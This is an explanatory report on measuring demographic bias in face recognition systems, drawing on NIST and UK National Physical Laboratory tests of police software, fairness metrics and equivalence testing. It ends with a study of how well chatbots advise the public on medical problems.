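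Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's sex is not face recognition. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a researcher at the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *analysis*, which estimates something about the person in an image, from *recognition*, which establishes who the person is. A product could do one well and the other badly. However, the objection leaves open whether recognition has similar gaps.

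### Matching faces

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each of two photographs into a list of numbers, then calculates how similar the lists are. If the similarity score reaches a set threshold, the system treats the photographs as a match.

In *one-to-one* matching, the system compares a person with a single photograph, such as the one in a traveller's passport. The *false match rate* is the share of pairs of photographs of different people that the system wrongly matches. The *missed match rate*, which NIST calls the false non-match rate, is the share of pairs of the same person that it fails to match.

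In a *one-to-many* search, the system compares a person with everyone in a database. The *false alarm rate*, or false positive identification rate, is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns a match.

The harm an error causes depends on how the system is used. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of a pharmacist who has to pass a one-to-one check before dispensing drugs. A missed match means the pharmacist has to try again, whereas a false match lets someone else commit fraud in the pharmacist's name. At a stadium that searches for banned fans, almost nobody who walks past is on the list, so false alarms affect innocent people. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a system used by the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches, and in 2023 it banned the company from using such systems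 for five years.

### NIST's 2019 study

In NIST's continuing test of face recognition, developers submit their software and the agency runs it on secret photographs, much as Chadda and colleagues propose for AI products in general. In 2019 NIST published a study of demographic differences that used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI supplied the photographs, and none came from social media or surveillance cameras. The four collections were police mugshots, visa photographs, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at US borders. According to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*, the 189 algorithms in the study came from 99 developers.

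The records gave each person's sex, age, and either race or country of birth. NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while missed match rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. False matches were most common among people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among people born in Eastern Europe. False matches were also more common among women than men, though this difference was smaller. Some algorithms from China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the gaps depend partly on whose faces the developers used for training.

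NIST attributes many missed matches to poor photography. Underexposure hides detail in dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height captures very tall people at an angle. Better lighting and cameras can reduce these errors. False matches occur even between excellent portraits, so reducing them usually requires a better algorithm or a stricter threshold.

### One threshold, unequal error rates

If a network has seen few faces from some group, it may learn less about what distinguishes them and give pairs of different people in that group higher similarity scores. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average score is 0 in group one and 1 in group two. The false match rates are then:

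| Threshold | Group one | Group two | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 |

A stricter threshold lowers both rates but increases the ratio between them, because the tail of a bell curve falls away faster the further out it goes. This helps explain how modest differences in scores can produce 100-fold differences in rates. Ratios for two algorithms are therefore comparable only if the auditor sets their thresholds by the same rule. In its one-to-one table of false matches, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (FRTE stands for Face Recognition Technology Evaluation) sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000.

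In the example, a threshold of 4 for group one and 5 for group two would equalise the rates. But a passer-by's group is usually unknown, so the system would first have to estimate the person's sex and ethnicity, and wrong estimates would lead it to apply the wrong threshold. A test that gives each group its own best threshold therefore describes a system that few people will ever use. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports such results only for comparison with older work and advises against the practice because it makes algorithms look fairer than they are. The paper explains that the international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends one threshold for everyone and separate error rates for each group.

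NIST advises operators to base the threshold on the group with the highest false match rate. In the example, that would mean a threshold of 5 for everyone. Group two's false match rate would fall to 1 in 32,000 and group one's to about 1 in 3.5 million, but the system would miss more true matches in both groups.

### From pairs to databases

The industry's main reply to the 2019 study was that false match rates were low even where the ratios between groups were high. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that false match rates were below 1% in nearly all comparisons between countries, except for Somalia. Of 116 algorithms tested on mugshots, only four had a rate above 1% for any group.

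For unlocking a phone, that is a reasonable reply. For searching a database it isn't, because each search gives the system many chances to make a mistake. If the algorithm compares the person with N others in turn, and each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match, then

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N.

With a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 people in the database, the false alarm rate is 63%.

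The make-up of the database also matters, because most false matches occur between people of the same sex and from the same region. In results Grother presented in June 2026, one algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 1,550 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 who were both born in Ghana. If one man was born in Ghana and the other in Poland, the rate was about 1 in a million or lower. NIST measures false match rates by comparing people of the same sex, age group and region, because most random pairs would be easy to tell apart.

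NIST works through an example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men in the database. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. For women who are not in the database, the formula gives a false alarm rate of 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or 18%. For men it is 0.8%. Although women are a fifth of the database, they have more than 20 times as many false alarms per search as men.

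The formula fails for some algorithms because their developers adjust each score according to the other faces in the database, or organise the faces so that the system doesn't have to compare every one. Some of these methods keep the false alarm rate steady as the database grows, so auditors have to test database searches directly instead of calculating the result from one-to-one matching.

Police investigators often use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps the eight most similar, however low their scores. If the culprit isn't in the database, all eight are innocent, so the algorithm's false alarm rate is 100% for every group. An audit of the algorithm can't measure how often somebody wrongly becomes a suspect, because that then depends on the person who reviews the list and on the other evidence in the case.

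### Recent results

NIST's December 2025 account of its database tests covers eight groups, made up of women and men from East Asia, South Asia, West Africa and Eastern Europe. The agency has no record of people's ethnicity, so it uses their country of birth instead. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excluded Britain, France and the United States. The results are therefore less direct evidence about, for example, Black people born in London.

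The database contained photographs of about 350,000 people taken at US borders, and NIST searched it with 858,098 better-quality photographs from visa-style applications. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 2 in 1,000 searches for East European women who were not in the database would raise a false alarm. With one algorithm, no group's rate was more than 3 times as high, but with the worst of NIST's examples, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 400 in 1,000.

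Part of that gap comes from the database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. With equal numbers, the rate for East Asian women would still be at least about 60 times that for East European women. NIST makes the same correction by dividing each group's false alarm rate by the number of its members in the database. The corrected rate for West African women was 4 times that for East European women with one algorithm and 60 times with another.

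Age widens the differences further. One algorithm in the one-to-one test had a false match rate of 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. Combining all ages or both sexes would have hidden the last figure, the same problem that *Gender Shades* showed.

NIST notes that some developers have addressed the gaps since 2019 and that a few algorithms are now fairly insensitive to demographic differences. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* had already reported a decline in bias in 2022. But NIST still finds that leading algorithms generally make more false matches among women, among Asian and African people, and among the old and the very young. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that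 the gaps remained in the latest one-to-one results. Modern algorithms differ enough that a buyer can avoid most of the problem by picking a good one.

Missed matches are now rare among adults with good, recent photographs. For the talk in June 2026, Grother added his own portrait from 2004 to a database of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms searched for him using difficult photographs. They found him even from a picture taken in full profile ten years after the portrait. Children are harder to match because their faces change quickly. In a search of 1.6 million border photographs, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men whose stored pictures had been taken ten years earlier, in their early teens. It worked best for people aged 30 to 60.

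Critics have argued that NIST's photographs are too good to represent the images these systems handle in practice. NIST accepts that it can't reproduce every kind of bad image, but replies that the large gaps in false matches appear even with good ones. Poor images could widen or narrow those gaps, depending on the algorithm. NIST's reply is a fair defence of the finding that gaps exist, but an operator can't use it to predict how large they will be on a particular camera, so tests under street conditions, such as those in Britain, are also necessary.

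### Inequality in one number

An algorithm tested on two sexes, five age groups and five regions has 50 false match rates, one for each combination. Buyers and regulators want a single number, and *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* describes how NIST's 2019 results led researchers to propose several ways of summarising the rates in one figure.

An early proposal, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, takes the largest difference between any two groups' false match rates and the largest difference between their missed match rates, then subtracts a weighted average of the two from 1. This makes it insensitive to rare errors. If the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for one group and 1 in 1,000 for another, the difference is only 0.00099. If both kinds of error have equal weight and the groups have the same missed match rate, the score is 0.9995 out of 1, even though one group has 100 times the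 other's false match rate. Howard and colleagues later proposed a measure based on the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure income inequality. According to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), they showed that it was easier to interpret than earlier measures.

NIST's tables include several measures based on ratios, as well as the Gini coefficient:

- The worst rate divided by the best.
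- The worst rate divided by the ordinary average.
- The worst rate divided by the geometric mean, which for n groups is the nth root of their rates multiplied together. A single very high rate raises it less than it raises the ordinary average.
- The Gini coefficient, which in its 0-to-1 form is the average difference between two groups' rates, divided by twice the average rate. Zero means that all the rates are equal.

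These measures can disagree. Suppose that three systems have the following false matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches in each group | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 4, 4, 4, 16 | 2, 2, 12, 12 |
| Worst ÷ best | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Worst ÷ average | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

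For system C, the six differences between pairs of groups are 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 and 10, which average 6.67. Dividing this by 14, twice the average rate of 7, gives 0.48.

System A is the least equal of the three when the auditor divides the worst group's false match rate by the best group's, but the most equal by every other measure. Its ratio is high because one group has unusually few false matches, while the other three have the same rate. In system B, one group has a much higher rate than the rest. B is less equal than system C when the auditor divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, but more equal by the Gini coefficient, which takes account of the fact that half of C's groups have higher rates than the other half.

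NIST says that ISO/IEC 19795-10 requires these last two measures, which rank B and C in opposite order. The standard doesn't give either measure priority or reduce fairness to one number. An auditor who cares most about the group with the most errors would prefer C, and one who cares about the spread across all groups would prefer B.

A test may find no false matches in a small group. The best rate and the geometric mean are then both zero, so a ratio that divides by either is undefined. The worst of 50 measured rates is also likely to be partly due to chance, particularly if some groups supplied few photographs.

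Research in 2026 has examined what this means for certification. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied common measures to the same face recognition models, found that the results could conflict, and proposed an index of how much the measures disagree. The testing company Fime and academic partners compared 19 measures and concluded that the right choice depends on the type of bias being assessed (Fime, *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*). They also found that no single measure is reliable on its own, as Sanon (2026) reports in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*.

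If a company can choose the measure after seeing its results, it can probably find one that makes its product look good. A certifier can prevent this by fixing the measures, the groups and the rule for setting the threshold before the test. The certifier should also publish each group's error rates, because none of the four measures in the table changes if every rate doubles. A system with 100 false matches per 100,000 comparisons in every group would get a perfect score on all four but would be worse for every group than systems A, B and C.

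## British police face recognition in the laboratory and on the street

British police use face recognition mainly in two ways. In a *retrospective* search, they compare a face in an image from a crime, such as a security camera still, with photographs of people who have been in custody. In *live* use, software compares the faces of people filmed on a busy street with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. The Home Office and police bodies have commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, to test software for both. NPL ran products from four companies on the same volunteers, and in one case researchers also tested a police force's system on a real street.

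### One test set for four products

Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) describes how NPL built the test set in the summer of 2022, at first to test software from the Japanese company NEC. According to the later reports, the set included 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. They included 168 White, 111 Black and 98 Asian people, with roughly as many women as men in each group.

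NPL took custody-style pictures of the volunteers, photographed them with a police phone and ordinary cameras, and asked them to take selfies. Volunteers could wear hats and sunglasses in most of the pictures, but staff retook phone pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes. Most faces were sharp, large and turned to the camera, while stills from security cameras are often much worse.

NPL then added about 180,000 real custody images from the Metropolitan Police, about 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnicity (Asian, Black or White). Balancing the database removed one cause of unequal error rates but made it unlike a real one, in which White men greatly outnumber Black women.

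Each product ran two kinds of search. In the first, the database included the volunteer's own custody-style picture, and NPL counted how often the software found it. In the second, the database didn't include that picture, so any match was a false positive. The photograph tests consisted of 3,513 searches of the first kind and 3,914 of the second.

To test live recognition, the volunteers joined the crowds at five real police deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. Most walked past the cameras about ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on their badges after each walk. NPL later replayed the video through the software.

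NPL's reports on the other three products are *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), on the German company Cognitec; *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), on the French company Idemia; and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), on the Israeli company Corsight. Each company has its own scale for thresholds.

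| Product and images | Threshold | Right person found | False positives | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, street video | 0.60 | 89% | 0.30% | Found under-21s less often (84%) |
| | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | More false positives for Black people |
| Cognitec, photographs | 0.90 | 92% | 0% | Found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black people |
| | 0.80 | 99% | 2.7% | More false positives for Black and Asian people, and for women |
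| Idemia, photographs | 3,500 | 100% | 0% | None |
| Corsight, street video | 55 | 89% | 0.17% | None statistically significant |
| | 50 | 92% | 0.52% | More false positives for Black women |

The video results aren't comparable with the photograph results, because recognising somebody walking through a crowd is harder. In the photograph tests without a threshold, NEC's software ranked the right person first in every search, and Cognitec's did so in all but three.

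Idemia's software will run the Home Office's new face-matching service. It made no mistakes on the photographs at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981, because every correct match scored at least 3,981 and every wrong one at most 3,051. NPL found this range from the scores on these photographs, so the gap might be smaller or absent with other photographs, particularly poor ones. Accuracy differed between groups outside this range. At a threshold where the software found 95% of people overall, it found 98% of Asian men but 90% of Black women.

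### The Police National Database

Cognitec's software searches the Police National Database, which contains more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. NPL's results for it depended heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
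|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was over 100 times the rate for White people. That ratio is very uncertain because the White figure comes from a single volunteer, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Nearly all of the false positives among Black people came from women, and the rate for Black men was only 0.4%. Among Asian people, the rate was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), although that difference could be chance.

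A false positive in a retrospective search harms someone in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the unidentified person in the image. When the police search for a Black woman, the people at risk are mostly other Black women with custody photographs.

With the threshold set at 0.90, the software produced no false positives in the test, but it missed 17% of Black men compared with 1% of Asian men. NPL considers misses less serious than false positives because they leave a suspect unidentified rather than implicating an innocent person, though victims of the crime may disagree.

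NPL also estimated which groups would appear at the top of the list of wrong matches if searches reflected arrest figures instead of equal numbers from each group. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of these wrong matches fell from 37% to 9%, and White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. NPL concluded that the mix of people the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

That is true of the totals, but the figures also show how biased the algorithm is. In the arrest data NPL used, Black women made up 1% of arrests and White men 69%. Black women's share of the wrong matches was therefore nine times their share of the searches, while White men's was less than half of theirs. Part of this excess comes from NPL's balanced database, in which one image in six showed a Black woman. A real database would contain fewer Black women for the software to match wrongly.

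The real database has 19 million images, over 100 times as many as NPL's 180,000. At a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate of 0.2% could rise to almost 20% if every comparison carried the same independent risk of a false match. The true figure would probably be lower, because a few people account for many of the false matches, but a threshold that produced no false positives on NPL's database may well produce some on the real one.

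### Who chose the threshold

Suppose police run 1,000 searches with photographs like NPL's, and the culprit is in the database in half of them. At a threshold of 0.70, the software finds 499 of the 500 culprits, but 163 of the other 500 searches return only innocent people. At 0.90, it finds 460 culprits, 39 fewer, but no search returns only innocent people.

Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a false lead does, how carefully officers check it and how serious the crime is. It also depends on image quality, because the right person gets a lower score when the picture is blurred. On real security footage, a threshold of 0.90 would probably lose many more than 39 correct leads. NPL notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the images they use, but they can't work out by how much from its photographs.

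Police made this choice in private. In December 2025, Liberty Investigates and the Guardian reported, based on official documents, that the bias had been known for over a year. Forces had successfully argued against a measure to reduce it, complaining that the more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects. As the example shows, a stricter threshold should produce fewer potential suspects, and the drop doesn't show how many of the lost suspects were guilty. The forces could have checked this on old cases in which other evidence had identified the culprit, by counting how many culprits the stricter setting would have missed.

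NPL's report on Cognitec became public on 5 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) the same day. It said it had learned of the bias only the week before, which it called disappointing given its regular contact with the Home Office and police about the technology.

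The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expressed confidence that police training and procedures protect the public from the bias, and asked the police inspectorate to check. NPL's tests can't show whether that confidence is justified, because NPL deliberately left out officers' review of the matches.

### From replayed video to the street

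In NPL's test of live recognition, Corsight's software recognised the volunteers on 89% of their walks at a threshold of 55. With a watchlist of 180,000 images, it raised seven false alerts in 3,988 walks. Police watchlists are much smaller, so NPL scaled the rate down in proportion. With 18,000 images, NPL expects one false alert for every 5,700 passers-by. It estimated that 35,000 people walked past on one of its days on Oxford Street, which would mean about six false alerts.

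NPL's judgement of the system's fairness depended on the size of the watchlist as well as the threshold. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 images on the watchlist, the expected false positive rate for Black women was 0.27%. College of Policing guidance suggests that the rate should be below 0.1% in most situations, so NPL judged the system "not equitable". With 1,800 images and the same threshold, the expected rate was 0.03%, and NPL judged the system equitable.

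Researchers at the University of Cambridge tested Essex Police's live system, which also uses Corsight's software, on the street with 188 volunteers. The system recognised people on the watchlist 50.7% of the time, and recognised Black participants significantly more often than other participants.

The number of volunteers can't explain the gap between 89% in one test and 51% in the other. Even if each of the 188 volunteers counted only once, the margin of error would be about 7 points. A stricter threshold wouldn't explain the whole gap either, since NPL still measured 83% at a threshold of 63, the highest in its tables.

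The results could depend heavily on the software version NPL tested, Apollo 4, because updates can change accuracy considerably. Earlier versions of NEC's software recognised 72% of people in street trials, with a false alert for about 1 in 1,000 passers-by. The version that Mansfield tested in 2022 recognised 89%, with an expected false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000, even on a larger watchlist.

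NPL's conditions were also favourable. All five days were bright and sunny. The volunteers were told to walk through the cameras' view without looking down at their phones. Their watchlist photographs were taken the same day, whereas a wanted person's custody photograph may be years old. Because NPL replayed recorded video, the software didn't have to keep up with a live crowd.

Mansfield's results for NEC show how much such details can matter. The software recognised 91% of people when the street was quieter and 85% when it was busier. On the most crowded day it recognised 91% of taller volunteers but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. In Cardiff, where the temperature reached 33 °C, the cameras failed, and the police replaced them with a single camera that they had no time to set up properly. Recognition was much worse until NPL reran the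 video with settings that accepted smaller faces and faces turned further from the camera.

Corsight's recognition rate varied only between 84% and 93% across the five days. For bad weather or a worse camera position to explain the fall to 51% in Essex, the effect would have to be much larger than anything NPL recorded. A different software version, or several causes together, seems more likely.

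The two tests partly agree about ethnicity. Corsight's software recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men. NPL found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a threshold of 55, but at 40 the difference was significant, and Black people were recognised most often. More of NPL's Black volunteers came on the day with the best recognition rate, which explains part of this pattern, but perhaps not all of it.

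A difference between groups is also easier to detect when recognition is poor. Suppose match scores follow a bell curve and one group's scores are higher by 0.3 standard deviations. If the software recognises 89% of the lower-scoring group, it will recognise about 94% of the other, a gap of 5 points. If it recognises only 50% of the first group, it will recognise about 62% of the other, a gap of 12 points. The Cambridge test could therefore have found a significant difference with fewer volunteers even if the underlying bias was the same.

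This bias is different from the one in the Police National Database. A Black person on the watchlist was more likely to be caught than a White person wanted for the same offence, but this doesn't mean that the system stopped more innocent Black people.

Essex Police paused its live deployments because of possible risks to accuracy and fairness before the data protection regulator audited the force, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). It has since resumed them. NPL's result supports the decision to resume only for the software version, threshold and watchlist sizes NPL tested. Even for those, a replay of footage from sunny days in 2022 is weak evidence of how the system performs on a street in Essex. Repeating the Cambridge test with the current software and settings would provide much stronger evidence.

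### When a difference isn't significant

NPL calls a system equitable if there is no difference between groups, if the differences are not statistically significant, or if they would have no real consequences for the people affected. The last criterion is sensible, because a gap between one false alert in a million and one in two million is too small to matter. The significance criterion is much weaker, because almost any system would meet it in a test with only 20 volunteers.

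NPL chose a larger group for this reason, and its 180,000-image watchlist produced more false alerts to analyse than a realistic one would have. Its tests could still miss substantial gaps. The volunteers' individual recognition rates in the live tests had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, so with 111 Black and 168 White volunteers, NPL had at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the two groups only if the gap was about 7 points or more.

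At a threshold of 0.85, Cognitec's false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, but NPL considered the differences between groups too small to be statistically significant. By the criterion of statistical significance, these rates would count as equitable.

Whether the results show a difference between groups also depends on the choice of statistical test. With NEC's software at a threshold of 0.60, seven volunteers had false alerts, and Mansfield reported no significant imbalance between groups. But all seven were aged 21 to 30, and that age group made 26% of the walks. If the risk were the same for every age group, the chance of all seven falling into the same one of the four groups would be about 1 in 4,000. None of the seven was White, although White volunteers made 45% of the walks. Such alerts would be so rare on a realistic watchlist that the difference might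 not matter, but there is still evidence of one.

False alerts also cluster in particular people. Corsight's seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three volunteers. The published averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, who set off an alert on half of her ten walks. These five alerts are therefore not independent pieces of evidence about Black women. They still should not be dismissed, because one affected woman out of 60 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%.

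The same problem affects the most reassuring result for Cognitec's software, its lack of false positives at 0.90. The 3,914 searches involved only 401 people, with about ten pictures each, so they may not be independent. If they were, the rule of three would suggest a false positive rate below 0.08%. But if all pictures of one person gave the same result, NPL would in effect have made only 401 searches, and the limit would be 0.75%. For the 60 Black women, it would be 5%.

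The truth lies between these extremes, and statisticians estimate it with the *effective sample size*:

effective number of searches = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of searches, m is the number per person, and r measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). NPL's figures allow a rough estimate of r. At a threshold of 0.80, the standard error of the false positive rate was about 0.5 percentage points, twice what it would have been if the searches were independent. That makes r about 0.3 and the effective number of searches about 1,000. If r is similar at 0.90, the limit on the false positive rate is about 0.3% overall and 2% for Black women.

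NPL avoided this mistake when it tested for differences between groups in the live data. It calculated a rate for each volunteer and then compared the volunteers, so somebody with ten walks counted as one person. An auditor who put all 3,988 walks into an ordinary statistical test would get standard errors that were too small and might report differences due to a few unusual faces.

### Showing that a gap is small

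*Equivalence testing* assumes that the gap between groups is too large unless the auditor can show that it isn't, whereas an ordinary significance test assumes that the groups are equal unless the data contradict this. With equivalence testing, a test with too few people therefore fails instead of passing.

The auditor first decides how large a gap between the groups would be acceptable, say 5 percentage points in either direction. After the test, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. With this rule, the auditor has at most a 5% chance of declaring the groups equivalent when the true gap is 5 points or more.

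At threshold 55, Corsight's software recognised 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of White ones, a gap of 3.2 percentage points with a 90% interval from about −0.3 to 6.7. The gap is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. An equivalence test with a limit of 5 points is also inconclusive, because the interval extends beyond 5. The trial was too small to establish whether the recognition rates differed or were equivalent within that limit.

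For two groups whose true rates are equal, the number of people needed in each for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about

n = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / limit²

With a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points, a limit of 5 points requires about 270 people per group, and a limit of 3 requires about 760. The required sample size grows quickly as the limit shrinks, which is a reason to choose the limit carefully but not to replace the question with an easier one.

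For false alerts, a maximum rate for every group makes more sense than a maximum gap between groups. The College of Policing's figure of 1 in 1,000 could serve as the limit. NPL's oversized watchlist makes this limit easier to test. If false alerts rise in proportion to watchlist size, a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 18,000 images corresponds to 1 in 100 with 180,000. An auditor could then support the claim that the system meets the limit for Black women by testing about 300 of them, rather than about 3,000, and finding no false alerts. NPL tested 60, one of whom had false alerts.

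Equivalence testing also prevents the opposite mistake of treating a trivial gap as important. In a test with 100,000 people, a gap of half a point could be statistically significant even if it made no practical difference, but the system would easily pass a 5-point equivalence test. The police and their regulators should decide what counts as a small gap, after consulting the people affected and before anyone sees the results.

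### Inspections in 2026

The regulator and the inspectorate examined how officers use the software, which NPL had left out. The ICO (2025) first audited the South Wales and Gwent forces, stressing that data protection law requires any use of people's faces to be lawful, fair and proportionate. In August 2026 it published a wider report on face recognition in law enforcement. The ICO's audits of a sample of forces had mixed results, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

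Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live recognition than for retrospective searches. The regulator told forces to keep clear records, obtain images from appropriate sources and delete them on time. It also told them to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias. A force can't meet the demands on accuracy and bias just by citing an NPL report, because NPL didn't test the force's own images, database or threshold.

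The police inspectorate published its report on retrospective searches on 11 November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that UK police made 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The 74% figure doesn't show how many of the matches were right, and a looser threshold would raise it by adding innocent people.

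According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a match is only a lead that requires further enquiries before they act on it. Others knew but didn't always check enough, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. This weakens the Home Office's argument that training and procedures protect the public from the algorithm's bias. If officers don't check matches properly, more innocent people will come under suspicion in groups with more false positives.

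The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some users had searched with blurred images or images containing several faces, which NPL's photographs did not include. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. This is a privacy problem, and it also exposes people who shouldn't be in the database to false matches.

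Missing records make these errors hard to count. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, quoted in Bot Mutiny, pointed out that police don't always log their searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that police remain committed to using the technology responsibly. He also welcomed the inspectors' recognition of its possibilities.

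The inspectors concluded that the law had not kept up and called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. A week earlier, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office had announced plans for new legislation and an independent watchdog.

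## Medical advice from chatbots

The National Physical Laboratory knew that its tests had to represent police cameras, a watchlist and the people who walk past the cameras. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, has no fixed task or population. One user asks it about a rash, another asks about a tenancy agreement, and a third is a doctor checking a dose.

### Choosing a use and a set of users

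Most developers don't disclose their language models' training data, so an outside auditor can't measure how much a test set differs from it. New or secret questions still guard against leaked answers. But if a model was trained on thousands of web pages about gallstones, a new exam question about gallstones will contain little that wasn't in its training data.

An exam question gives the patient's age, history and every relevant symptom in one paragraph, while somebody at home might type "bad stomach ache after dinner, is it stress?" The change from exam questions to conversations is probably the distribution shift most worth testing in a medical chatbot.

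Test data can only be representative of a particular use and set of users, so the auditor has to choose those first. For medical advice to the public, the auditor must decide who is asking, which problems they have, and what counts as a good answer. The auditor can match a sample to the census if the users are all British adults, but only chatbot companies have the records to describe the people who already ask chatbots about their health.

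The auditor also has to keep the model version and the operator's standing instructions constant, because both can change the answers. Bhansali (2025) tested instructions meant to reduce socioeconomic bias in clinical recommendations. Some gaps remained, and the instructions' effect varied between models.

### The same models with and without users

One in six American adults asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to a survey cited in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Oxford, focused on UK adults using chatbots to decide at home what to do about a health problem.

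Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

The researchers then recruited 1,298 people and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or a control group, with each group matched to the UK population. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

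| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named one in a third of cases, that ratio implies the control group did so in about 47%.

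The fall from the models' average of 94.9% to the users' 34.5% splits into two parts:

94.9 − 34.5 = (94.9 − 68.6) + (68.6 − 34.5)

About 26 points of the drop came from conversations in which the model didn't name a relevant condition, often because the user had left out something important. The other 34 points came from conversations in which the model named one but the user didn't include it in their answer.

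Part of the second loss comes from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that list more conditions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were right, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A user who copied down every suggestion would have scored as well as the chatbot.

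A patient's health depends more on the course of action than on the name of the condition. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56% of the time, compared with 43% for the people in the study. Perfect communication between user and model would therefore have closed a gap of about 13 points, compared with about 60 points for naming the condition.

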